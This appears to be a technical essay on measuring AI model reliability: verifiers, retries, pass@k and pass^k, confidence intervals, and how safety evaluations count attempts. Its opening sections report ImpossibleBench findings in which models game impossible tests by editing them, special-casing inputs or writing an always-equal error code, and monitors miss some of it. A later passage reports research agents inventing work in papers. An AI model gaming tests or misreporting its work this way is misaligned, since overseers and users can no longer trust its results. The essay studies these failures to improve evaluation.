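The analysis so far assumes that wrong answers pass by accident. A model that can read the tests, or that learns from each rejection, can also write an answer designed only to pass. The false-pass rate then depends on the model's strategy and can rise from one attempt to the next. The ceiling formula assumes a fixed rate, so it may be too optimistic.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat when they can't pass the tests honestly. They took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, either by altering one expected result or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed, so any pass counted as cheating.

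GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one altered result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one altered result. To pass, models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or made a function return a different result on its second call. In one example from *ImpossibleBench*, a test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 submitted correct solutions five times and failed each time, then passed by writing an error code that counted as equal to any string.

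Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original problems. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on those problems and prevented the simplest form of cheating, editing the tests. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated that way, but it did not stop models from writing code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

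Letting models submit several times, with feedback, raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the versions with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%. Some of the three-point gain may come from cheating too. Zhong and colleagues read some of the solutions to the original problems that a monitoring model had flagged, and found that most of them exploited the tests.

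Cheating also depended on whether the model could report a problem and on how the prompt was worded. When GPT-5 could end the task by reporting a problem to a human, its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. On LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop if a test was flawed instead of to "pass all tests". The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original problems, so an ordinary benchmark result would not have revealed the difference in cheating.

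These percentages don't measure how often false passes occur in normal work, where a model can usually pass by solving the problem. The models are also more than a year old. But a second verifier may not catch what the first one misses. In the experiment, Claude models that read the records of successful cheating caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench ones. Some of the solutions they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as the need to stay compatible with older code.

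## How can a model's unassisted reliability be measured?

An evaluator with access to the harness can find out how much of a score comes from verifiers in five steps:

1. Read the harness's code and list every point where it accepts, rejects, repeats or excludes an output.
2. Log all outputs, including rejected ones, and what the harness did with each.
3. Score the first output for each task.
4. Run the tasks again with each verifier switched off.
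5. Compare the results task by task.

For tasks with a single answer, the first three steps are often nearly enough. Suppose a harness gives a coding model 100 tasks. It re-prompts the model when it can't parse a reply, allows two more attempts after a failed test, and drops any task that runs out of time. Ten tasks are dropped, and the harness reports that the model solved 63 of the remaining 90, or 70%. The log shows that 45 of the 63 solutions were first outputs, 6 came after a reply that couldn't be parsed, and 12 came after a failed test. If timeouts count as failures, the first-output score is 45 out of 100, or 45%.

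### Finding and logging the checks

Some checks are part of the task, and the evaluator should leave them on. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues, the agent gets an error if it tries to use a payment method that the customer doesn't have. A real shop's software would do the same. But the airline software in τ-bench doesn't check how many bags a passenger has to pay for, so the agent must apply the baggage policy itself. A harness that corrected the number of bags would do part of the task for the agent.

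The list should include any rule that applies to only one model. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) state that the harness for *Claw-Eval*, a suite of 300 agent tasks, has no prompt, branch or retry rule specific to a model. Without that assurance, readers couldn't rule out that a difference between two models' scores came from their retry rules.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a minimum record for each run. It includes the task, the software versions, the budget, how far the agent got, how the run ended and the harness configuration. That configuration covers the model, prompts, tools, memory, verifier, error-recovery procedure and any points where a person takes over. The paper also recommends recording what share of the required checks ran in time, because a verifier can be listed in the configuration but never run.

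A script is probably better than a language model at finding retries and rejections in these records, partly because retries are easy to define by a fixed rule. Ye and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to grade full transcripts of agents' work. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations found by their own system, which relied mainly on matching the agents' actions against fixed rules. The model missed the same 12 when it was also given the logs of the services that the agents had used.

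### Why first outputs are not always enough

In a task with many steps, later steps depend on earlier corrections. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per task, and the log shows that 98% of its first outputs were acceptable. If any uncorrected mistake would ruin the task, the agent would complete only 0.98^50, or about 36%, of its tasks without the verifier. If the agent could notice and repair every mistake by itself, it would do as well as it did with the verifier. We can't tell from the log which case is closer to the truth, because the harness corrected each mistake before it had any consequences.

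A correction also changes what the model reads next. An error message about formatting at step 3 may prevent the same mistake at every later step, so the model's first output at each step from step 4 onwards is no longer unassisted.

Even a small difference between runs can change the result. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a task in Django, a web framework. The model then searched a single file in one run, which led to a patch in the wrong place, and a whole directory in the other, which led to a correct solution.

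A model may also behave differently on its first attempt if it knows it can retry. For example, it might submit a quick guess to see whether it passes. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Models in ImpossibleBench cheated slightly more often when they could submit several times, but that result covers all submissions, not just the first.

Other details of the prompt can affect the results. *Beyond Pass@k* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten short programming tasks under two agent names, with the same set-up otherwise. The model's pass@5 was 98.8% under one name and 79.3% under the other.

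For single-answer tasks, an evaluator can measure the effect of announcing retries by comparing the first outputs in the original log with those from a new run whose prompt doesn't mention retries. Both sets of first outputs come before the harness intervenes, so any difference beyond chance comes from the announcement.

### Switching the verifiers off

Before the new runs, the evaluator has to decide how to handle outputs that the verifier would have rejected. For an agent, the simplest rule is to run the command and return whatever error an ordinary user would see. In chess, the evaluator needs a rule for illegal moves, and that rule can decide the result of most of a weak model's games.

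Switching off one verifier at a time can be misleading if two of them catch the same mistakes. For example, if a syntax check and a set of unit tests both reject broken code, removing either one may barely change the score, while removing both lowers it considerably. The evaluator therefore needs a run with all verifiers on, a run with all of them off, and separate runs with each one off by itself.

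Using the same tasks in every run makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks with a verifier and 50 without it. Let b be the number of tasks it solves only with the verifier, and c the number it solves only without. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a value above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. If b is 12 and c is 2, the value is 7.1, so the verifier very probably helped. If b is 30 and c is 20, the value is 2.0, and the same ten-point difference could easily be chance.

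*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks. The researchers ran each task three times, with and without up to five retries. In one version of the retries, the agent got no specific feedback on what had gone wrong. In another, a simulated user who could see the evaluation results explained the problem. A separate condition had no retries but used clearer instructions, which the researchers wrote with the help of the grading scripts.

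| Average success rate | Original | Clearer instructions | Plain retries | Retries with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Plain retries added 3 to 12 points, and retries with explanations added 7 to 22. The explanations also reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Kimi K2.5 from 19 points in the original condition to 5 points when both models had them.

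Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 more than five plain retries did, so part of its apparent unreliability came from ambiguous tasks. To address this problem while building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the instructions of every task that the model they used rarely or never solved.

### Measured gaps between pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Several studies in 2026 used pass^k, the measure that originated with τ-bench.

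*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks that involve answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising programs. The table combines its results with those of Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues on OSWorld, and Ye and colleagues on the 199 Claw-Eval tasks that don't require images or video.

| Agent | Benchmark | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
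|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | OSWorld | 10 | 57.6% | about 78% | about 36% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | SWE Atlas | 3 | 43.5% | – | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | SWE Atlas | 3 | 31.6% | – | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claw-Eval | 3 | – | 82.9% | 67.8% |
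| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claw-Eval | 3 | – | 82.9% | 57.8% |

A dash means the study gives no exact figure. GPT-5's pass@1 comes from a separate set of three runs. Claw-Eval reports an average score, but that score includes partial credit, so it isn't pass@1.

Results from different benchmarks are not comparable because their tasks and values of k differ. Within Claw-Eval, though, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on pass@3 but differ by ten points on pass^3. They would have received the same score under a harness with three attempts and an oracle verifier.

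Scores without a verifier still depend on the rest of the harness. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt with a harness called nano-agent. With R2E-Gym, it solved 35.4% in one attempt and about 60% with the best of five. In *SWE Atlas*, GPT-5.4 scored 38.0% with a harness that offers only a command line and 43.5% with OpenAI's Codex. But the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts (pass^3) rose only from 28.9% to 29.2%, a difference of one task, so Codex did not make the model noticeably more dependable.

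The broadest study of consistency is Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and on part of τ-bench. Accuracy improved a lot over this period, but reliability improved only slightly. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

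The study scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A weak model that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, which may explain some of the good results for small models. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it counts only successes. The study also used one harness per benchmark, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency came from the models rather than the harness.

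Grading errors can also make a model look unreliable. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, accuracy rose for every model they tested.

Repeating a task under identical conditions probably overstates how reliable an agent would be in everyday use. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, the share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs (pass^3) fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Ye and colleagues made up to 60% of calls to outside services fail or respond slowly. The share of tasks completed in at least one of three runs (pass@3) hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points.

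### How many runs does it take?

Ten runs of a task give only a rough estimate of a model's reliability. If a model succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 60–98% by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to 83–94%.

The uncertainty is much greater for the chance of a long series of successes. Nine successes in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of either 60% or 98%. At 60%, a model would succeed ten times in a row less than 1% of the time, while at 98% it would do so more than 80% of the time. Even after 90 successes in 100 runs, the chance of ten in a row could be anywhere from 15% to 57%.

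When every run succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't prove the success rate is 100%. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds more than 99% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs of SWE-bench Verified are needed to detect a difference between two agents. With typical variation between runs, each agent needs 2 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, 9 for a two-point difference, and 36 for a one-point difference.

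These numbers apply to the 500 tasks in that benchmark. Someone who wants to know how the agent would do on similar tasks faces a further uncertainty, because the benchmark contains only a sample of them. Milletarì and Kundu's hierarchical model, published in November 2026, keeps the two apart. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

v/M + q/(MN)

Here p is a task's true success rate, v is the variance of p across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p). Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

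Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated data for 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The average success rate is 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. If the evaluator treats the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks, the standard error appears to be only 2.5 points. Running 400 different tasks once each would actually reduce it to about 2.5 points. Running 80 tasks five times each would give about 3.8 points and would also allow an estimate of pass^k, which a single run per task can't provide.

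*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra et al.) reports a score of 43.5% for GPT-5.4, with a margin of error of 3.3 points that treats the three runs of each task as independent. If the 284 tasks are treated as a sample of a wider range of coding work, the reported pass@1 and pass^3 imply a margin of about 5 points. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.6 points.

### Common errors

Entering unit tests instead of attempts in the pass@k formula is a mistake because it makes the score depend on the number of tests. In an example from *Beyond Pass@k*, an agent that passes 2 of 5 tests gets a higher pass@5 than one that passes 4 of 10, although neither has solved its task. In the paper's trial on five SWE-bench Verified problems, Claude Code passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests but solved only one problem.

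Dropping runs that time out can also inflate the score, because difficult tasks tend to take longer and the dropped runs are therefore mostly failures. A run should count as a failure if the model used up its time, but rerunning the task is reasonable if the evaluator's server broke down. When the cause is unclear, the evaluator can report the score both ways, which in the opening example (63 successes, 10 timeouts) gives 63% and 70%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that the cost per success must include failed attempts, because otherwise an agent that often fails looks cheaper than it is.

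Evaluators can also underestimate pass^k if they calculate it by raising the average success rate to the power k, which treats all tasks as equally hard. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that the true value is never lower than this estimate if runs of the same task share its difficulty. It is often far higher. For Devstral-2, the estimated pass^5 is 10%, compared with the measured 49.1%. For GPT-5 on OSWorld, the estimated pass^10 is 0.4%, compared with about 36%.

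Multiplying averages is just as unreliable for a job with several stages. If an agent completes each of two stages on 70% of tasks, multiplying gives an estimate of 49% for the whole job. The actual rate could be as high as 70%, if the agent fails both stages on the same tasks, or as low as 40%, if no task fails at both stages.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends treating a large gap between the shortcut estimate and the measured value as a warning that the runs may not be independent, perhaps because they share a cache. Unequal difficulty produces a large gap even when runs are independent, so the gap is a reason to check for a shared cache, not evidence of one. Resetting the environment before every run is a more direct precaution, because a half-finished file left by the first run would make the second run a different task.

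### When a model checks its own work

Current models can check their own work within a single attempt, so a measure of unassisted reliability has to include this self-checking. Raghavendra and colleagues found that, near the end of an attempt, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran many more commands to test what they had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not show this pattern. All three used the minimal harness, which provides only a command line, so they chose for themselves whether to test.

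A check should count as the model's work if the model decides to make it and judges the result, using only tools it would have in real use. It should count as the harness's work if the evaluator's software runs the check automatically, decides whether to accept the output, or uses information a real user wouldn't have.

| What happens | Counts as |
|---|---|
| The model reconsiders its answer before giving it | Model |
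| The model writes its own tests and runs them | Model with a command line |
| The model chooses to run the project's existing tests | Model with a command line and those tests |
| The harness runs tests on each submission and sends back the failures | Harness |
| The harness asks the same model to review its answer | Harness |
| The harness compares the answer with a key and allows another attempt | Harness |

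Asking the same model to review its answer is a borderline case of assistance. No other system judges the answer, but the evaluator decided that a review would take place, and a user who simply asked the question would not get one. An instruction such as "test your work before submitting" is closer to unassisted work, because the model still has to choose the tests and act on the results, though the score is then conditional on that prompt.

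Tools make the boundary between assisted and unassisted work less clear, because a compiler or a test run gives the model outside information. The evaluator can measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without a command line. In the five-problem trial in *Beyond Pass@k*, Claude Code could edit files but not run commands, so the trial can't show how many more problems it would have solved if it had been able to test its patches.

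An evaluator may also be unable to see some of the checking. A company that offers a model over the internet could generate several answers on its own servers, select one and return only that. An outside tester would record that answer as the model's first output, so the score would measure the company's service, including any verifier inside it.

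## When is the score with a verifier the right one to use?

People usually read a test score as a forecast of how well a model will do some job. The forecast is only as good as the match between the test and the job, and a verifier present in only one of them is a mismatch. El Filali and Bedar point out that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on evidence from AI similarly ties a model's credibility to the context of use.

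A tool can perform much worse when conditions change, even when no verifier is involved. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute).

For verifiers there are four combinations. The figures below are for a model that solves 30% of problems in one attempt, and 83% with five attempts and an answer key:

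| | Verifier in use | No verifier in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier in the test** | Fair (test 83%, use 83%) | Overstates (test 83%, use 30%) |
| **No verifier in the test** | Understates (test 30%, use 83%) | Fair (test 30%, use 30%) |

A company that will run every answer through a reliable check, but chooses a model by its single-attempt score, underestimates the model's performance by 53 points here, as much as the opposite mistake would overestimate it. The same mistake can make a model look weaker than a human chess player whose website blocks illegal moves, or safer than it is when someone misusing it could check its outputs.

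The labels assume that the verifier helps. When a verifier screens a model's only attempt, as it did with Iyengar's coding agent, the score with the verifier can understate how well the model does alone.

### What has to hold for an assisted score to carry over

The score with a verifier is the right one to use only if the user has a verifier as good as the evaluator's. Suppose a model is right on 5% of attempts, and an evaluator gives it five attempts at each task and checks them against an answer key. The model scores 23%, and a user with the same key would know that it had failed the other 77% of tasks. If the user instead relies on tests that accept 5% of wrong answers, the success rate only falls to 21%. But on about another 20% of tasks, the user gets a wrong answer that passed the tests, which never happened in the evaluation.

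Failed attempts must also do no harm, and the attempts must be affordable. With a verifier that makes no mistakes, another attempt is worth making if

pV > (1 − p)H + C

where p is the chance of success, V the value of a right result, H the harm a failed attempt does, and C the cost of producing and checking it. Benchmarks normally treat H as zero and checking as free. If an attempt costs $2 to generate and an engineer paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it, C is $27. A model that succeeds 30% of the time then costs $90 per right answer, and one that succeeds 5% of the time costs $540.

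Finally, someone or something has to act on rejections. In a harness, software does this automatically. Elsewhere, a correct warning can fail to lead to a fix. For example, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to write research papers and send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and the experts rejected the finished papers.

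### Four uses

| | Same verifier available | Failed attempts harmless | Attempts affordable | Somebody acts on rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Code with a strong test suite | Nearly | Yes, before release | Usually | If the team requires passing tests |
| Written advice nobody can check quickly | No | Only if nobody follows it | Rarely | Rarely |
| Commands with irreversible effects | Sometimes | No | Depends mainly on the harm | Only if the check comes first |

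For formal proof, the score with a verifier is the right one, provided someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem. It predicts how often the user will get a valid proof. But the user may also want to learn from the proof, and a proof checker does not test whether people can. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense*, reported that mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, because they found the proof nearly incomprehensible.

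For code, the score with a verifier is close to the right one to use, because developers can discard patches that fail the tests. But tests for a new feature may not exist until someone writes them. Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs that passed the basic tests but were wrong did worse than correct ones on every measure of readability they tried, such as naming and comments, so the code most likely to need repair later is also harder to read. In security-sensitive software, where a missed bug can let an attacker in, even a small false-pass rate may rule out relying on the score with a verifier.

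Written advice fails the first condition. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives essay writing as an example of a task with little possibility of a verifier. If a harness uses a judge model to pick the best of ten essays, but the user gets one essay and no judge, the score for the first essay is the better guide to the quality the user will get.

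Judging a paper by its general appearance is a poor substitute for a verifier. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished research direction and a list of conditions that a follow-up paper had to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Yet the agents readily produced papers that looked like real follow-ups, and a reader without the records would have trouble catching the invented work.

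When commands are irreversible, the score with a verifier is the right one only if the check happens before the command runs. The model in the two-by-two table reaches 83% by failing about twice per task on average. A harness can reset the environment after each failure, but a payment to the wrong account can't be undone that way. If a failure does ten times as much harm as a success does good, the inequality above requires a success rate over 91% for even one unchecked attempt to be worth making.

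A verifier that inspects the command before it runs, such as a simulator or a person who must approve it, can make the assisted score relevant again. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that some apparent planning successes come from "forgiving" simulated worlds, where an agent can recover from its mistakes. They cite earlier studies that used ALFWorld, a household simulator, as an example. A high score in such a world is little evidence of how well an agent would perform where mistakes are permanent.

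### The case for judging the whole system

Kambhampati and colleagues describe NASA's planning as the work of many specialists and programs, each of which can at best report that it has no objection to a plan. Nobody rates the resulting mission on the planners' first draft. If people reach reliable results by proposing and checking, it seems arbitrary to test a model without the checks, and an unassisted score would not measure anything the system's users need to know.

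Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, builds a system on this principle. It works as a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics checks it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics assess matters like style, and may themselves be language models.
3. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The feedback can be a bare rejection, one error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair.
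4. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan.

The language model also translates plans into the formats the critics take as input, and helps human experts write the formal domain description the critics check plans against. The experts write this description once per domain and don't have to correct each plan.

The gains were large in some domains. When GPT-4 worked alone, an average of only about 12% of its plans ran without errors and reached the goal. VAL is a program that checks plans against a formal model. With up to 15 rounds of its feedback, language models solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, and 70% in Logistics, a delivery domain. Someone who had such a checker but relied on the 12% figure would have rejected a useful system.

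### The case for separate credit

The same paper contains the best argument for reporting the model separately. It attributes the guarantee of correctness to the hard critics. The language model determines how often the loop finds a plan at all.

Mystery Blocks World is Blocks World with the names of actions and objects disguised. The loop solved only about 10% of its problems, compared with 82% in the ordinary version, but every plan it returned was still correct according to the formal model. That guarantee doesn't depend on how many problems the loop solves. A program that wrote random plans would have the same guarantee, though it would hardly ever return one. The drop also shows that a score may not carry over to different tasks, even with the same kind of verifier.

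An evaluator can estimate how much the model contributes to a score by pairing the same verifier with a very weak generator. If the score barely drops, most of it came from the harness, as in the trade-records benchmark, where a script with no language model nearly matched two leading models. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that, for some planning problems, conventional planning software is orders of magnitude more efficient than a language model with critics.

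Crediting the model and the verifier separately matters most to someone who wants to use the model for a new task. The verifier's guarantee doesn't carry over to that task, and Stroebl and colleagues note that oracle verifiers are unavailable in most domains. Until someone builds a verifier for the new task, the user gets only the model's unassisted reliability.

The paper's broader claim, that language models cannot plan by themselves, is much less well supported today. Its evidence comes from GPT-4 and other models that predate reasoning models, and reasoning models can find many of their own mistakes. But even a better planner can't guarantee that its plans are correct, so the verifier still deserves credit for that guarantee, even if the claim about planning is wrong.

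### Is there a gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks?

Most scores come from tasks with automatic checks, which would matter less if models did equally well on other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has progressed rapidly where success is easy to verify, but see a "growing chasm" between that performance and performance on open-ended tasks.

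Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works there because software can check the answers. Developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. The model keeps the skill it gains this way when the verifier is gone, but that skill may be concentrated in the kinds of task that had verifiers in training.

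The most detailed evidence for the gap comes from Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The study covered only two cases, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also worked on this study, so it is not independent support for their view.

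Independent results support this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

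Models also appear to perform worse at work than on tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the best public models succeed half the time on checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The models and tasks differ, so the two figures give only a rough idea of the gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths at 80% success and finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores, which may account for part of the difference.

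Other results suggest that checkability is only part of the explanation. The research group Epoch AI gave agents the measurable goal of discovering a training technique as effective as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could measure their progress and still fell far short, so the difficulty seems to have been finding a new idea. Similarly, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), although code is usually among the easier things to test.

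The harness may explain some of the failures too. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, mentions experts who think a more constraining harness would have fixed some of the agents' problems. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. That makes it less likely that a fault in one particular harness caused them, but Kirgis and colleagues still plan to test better harnesses.

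Unrecorded human help could bias the evidence in the other direction, making the gap look smaller than it is, because a person who corrects an agent is acting as a verifier. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) found that almost every published evaluation of long, real-world tasks lacked at least one basic safeguard, such as a record of when people stepped in.

A gap exists, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. Showing growth would require repeating the same open-ended tests with successive models, and the two research questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues don't yet provide a trend. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. This is consistent with a growing gap, but it compares a measurement with a forecast. Kinniment and colleagues found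 that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

Running a coding benchmark without the verifier measures a model's unassisted performance, but only on tasks that software can grade. Someone choosing a model for open-ended work will probably learn more from a small trial on that work, with an expert reading the results.

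## What do repeated attempts mean in safety evaluations?

Some safety evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Others test whether it behaves safely, for example by leaving alone files it was told not to touch. One success in many attempts at a dangerous task may be enough to cause harm, so the relevant measure for dangerous capabilities is often pass@k. For safe behaviour, one failure in many runs may be enough, so the relevant measure is pass^k. Confusing the two can make a model look much safer than it is.

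### One success among many attempts

If a model succeeds at a harmful task on 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. But this figure applies to someone who can recognise a success. A person who has 20 answers, can't tell which one works and can act on only one of them succeeds 5% of the time, just as with a single attempt.

Many people would be somewhere in between. The formula for imperfect verifiers covers them too, if they act on the first answer that looks right to them:

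| How well the person can check | Chance of acting on a right answer within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Never mistaken | 64% |
| Accepts 5% of wrong answers | 45% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 21% |
| Cannot tell right from wrong | 5% |

A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone following a model's advice on a biology experiment may need weeks of laboratory work to find out. Twenty attempts therefore increase the danger more in hacking than in biology, even if each attempt is equally likely to succeed.

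A real defender may also notice failed attempts and stop the attacker. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack, the 64% chance of success falls to 33%.

Too few attempts cause the opposite error. If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who runs 20 has a 98% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the model lacks the capability. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts and recognise a success has a 63% chance of getting one.

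### One failure among many runs

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and an evaluator runs each scenario five times. If one clean run is enough to pass, the model fails about one scenario in ten billion. If all five runs must be clean, it passes about 95% of scenarios. Even 95% may be too reassuring for a widely used model, since a million runs at a 1% misbehaviour rate would include about 10,000 cases of misbehaviour.

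The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time in every scenario passes 95% of them under the stricter rule. A model that always misbehaves in one scenario out of 100, and never in the others, passes 99%. Repeating the same scenarios adds no information about the second model, and an evaluation that omits the bad scenario gives it a perfect score. Safety tests therefore need many different scenarios as well as repeated runs.

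Ordinary features of a harness can have the same effect as the lenient rule. For example, a model may try to delete a protected file, only for the test environment to block the command. The file is still there at the end, so a grader that checks only the final state records a clean run. If the harness prompts the model again after rejecting an output and keeps only the last output, the transcript won't show the misbehaviour either. A safety test has to grade what the model tried to do, including outputs the harness rejected.

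### How laboratories and evaluators count attempts

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The usual test for hacking is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model proves that its attack worked by finding a secret string on a target system. A real attacker would normally also know whether an attack had worked, so pass@k is a reasonable measure here, but organisations have chosen different values of k.

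Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges in Cybench, a public collection, when given ten attempts at each. OpenAI's system card for deep research (2025), an agent that searches the web and writes reports, estimates pass@12 from 16 runs per challenge. Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) allows 5 to 30 attempts at each challenge, depending on its complexity, and counts the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

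UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reported the attempts separately. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

These choices make a large difference on hard challenges. If a model solves a challenge on 5% of its attempts, the expected score for that challenge is:

| Method | Attempts that count | Expected score |
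|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, share of attempts | 1 | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 5 to 30 | 23% to 79% |
| Anthropic, Cybench | 10 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 46% |

Differences between the companies' headline scores therefore partly reflect their different values of k. OpenAI's method also gives rare successes a lot of weight. If only one of the 16 runs solves a challenge, the standard estimator gives a pass@12 of 75% and a pass@1 of 6%.

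UK AISI's way of reporting seems the most useful because it shows both that the attack is possible and that it usually fails. Ten attempts still leave a lot of uncertainty. With 3 successes, the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 11% to 60%.

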